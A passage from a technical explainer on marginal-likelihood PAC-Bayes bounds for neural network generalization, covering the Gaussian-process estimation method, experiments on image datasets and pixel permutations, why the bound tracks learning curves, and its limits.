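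The term ln(1/P(S)) is the KL divergence of this posterior from the prior, and it is the smallest possible for any posterior that makes zero training errors. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove that moving from weights to functions never increases the KL divergence, but most of the improvement probably comes from the choice of posterior. Restricting a prior over weights to all the weights that fit the data would give the same divergence, ln(1/P(S)). A Gaussian around one trained network covers only a tiny part of those weights, so its divergence is larger.

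### Estimating the marginal likelihood

Nobody can estimate a probability of e^−1,000 by drawing random networks and counting successes, so Valle-Pérez and Louis use a Gaussian approximation. As the layers get wider, the outputs of a random network on a fixed set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution, known as a Gaussian process, whose covariances depend on the architecture and the inputs. If positive outputs mean one class and negative outputs the other, P(S) is the probability that every output has the correct sign.

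We can calculate this exactly for two images. If their outputs have a correlation of 0.9, both are positive with probability 0.43, while the first is positive and the second negative with probability 0.07. Under the prior, matching labels are therefore about six times as probable as different ones. A dataset in which similar images usually have the same label gets a high marginal likelihood, and corrupting its labels lowers that likelihood.

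There is no exact formula for the probability of the signs for thousands of images, so the researchers estimated it with an approximation called expectation propagation. For complex architectures, they first estimated the covariances from random initialisations. The amount of computation grows with the cube of n, which limits the method to roughly 100,000 examples.

### What the function-based bound follows

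Valle-Pérez and Louis tested the bound on 19 architectures, trained to zero training error on two-class versions of five image datasets. With 10,000 images, the bound rose with label noise for both a convolutional and a fully connected network, and it ordered CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST and MNIST correctly. It also ranked three kinds of pooling correctly and followed the effect of depth on MNIST. For larger architectures trained on 15,000 images, it correlated clearly with test error, although the differences between architectures were small.

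Zhang and Louis ran their own dataset swap with ResNet-50 and found that the bound preserved both the order of the datasets and the differences in slope. The comparison is slightly uneven because they computed this bound on two-class versions of the datasets.

Zhang and Louis also shuffled the pixels of MNIST images. Applying one fixed permutation to every image makes no difference to a fully connected network but handicaps a convolutional one. Independent permutations destroy nearly all the useful information. (Each training image presumably had its own permutation, because the bound depends only on the training set and would not otherwise have changed for the fully connected network.)

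| Network | Pixels | Test error | Marginal-likelihood bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Original | About 3% | 14.2% |
| Fully connected | One permutation | About 3% | 14.2% |
| Fully connected | Independent permutations | 49–50% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Original | 1.4–2.5% | 10.1% |
| ResNet-50 | One permutation | 4.1–6.0% | 17.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Independent permutations | 44–46% | 50.4% |

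The bound followed every change, though on the original images it was more than four times the test error. The standard weight-based measure also tended to rise when the information disappeared, but it varied widely with the optimiser and stopping rule.

### Why it follows learning curves

Adding one example to the training set multiplies P(S) by the probability that a function drawn from the current posterior labels the new example correctly. If that function is wrong with small probability e, ln(1/P(S)) grows by −ln(1 − e), which is close to e. So ln(1/P(S)) is roughly the sum of the error rates at every earlier training-set size, and dividing by n gives their average.

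If the error falls as n^−α, with α between 0 and 1, this average approaches the current error divided by 1 − α. The bound therefore approaches twice the error when α = 0.5 and 1.25 times the error when α = 0.2, and in both cases it falls at the same rate as the error. These ratios hold only if the error probability varies little between examples. The ratio is larger if the posterior gives high probability to the wrong label for some of them.

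In the experiments, the measured exponents clustered by dataset and correlated well with the bound's exponents. The two sets of exponents differed somewhat in absolute value, which Valle-Pérez and Louis attribute to expectation propagation.

This derivation also shows that the bound contains something close to a held-out error, since each training example serves once as a test example before it updates the posterior. This helps explain the bound's success. Unlike a bound with a learned prior, it needs no data split, because it uses every example for both testing and training.

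### What it cannot follow

The marginal likelihood depends on the architecture and the training data, so it stays the same when an engineer changes the optimiser, learning rate or batch size. Zhang and Louis acknowledge that this stability is automatic. It also means that the marginal likelihood cannot help anyone choose those settings.

*Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) describes a more drastic case, in which researchers make a network generalise badly by training it on the correct examples plus an "attack set" of wrongly labelled ones. The network still fits the original training set S, so P(S) and the bound stay the same while the test error rises. The theorem still holds because it covers a function drawn at random from the posterior, and the attack steers training towards functions that such a draw would rarely produce.

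For ordinary training, Valle-Pérez and Louis rely on evidence that SGD finds functions with roughly the probabilities the posterior gives them. The theorem does not guarantee this. The approximations used to estimate P(S) also have no guaranteed accuracy, so the published values are estimates of a bound.

The computed bound cannot reflect the effect of width, because the Gaussian process describes infinitely wide networks. It also leaves out feature learning, in which a network adapts its internal representation of the inputs during training. Zhang and Louis discuss the objection that the bound may mainly measure how well the Gaussian process would perform. The derivation above supports this objection, since the sum consists of the Gaussian process's errors. The bound should therefore follow a trained network's loss where the network and the Gaussian process perform alike, as they do on these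 image datasets, but not where feature learning gives the network a large advantage.
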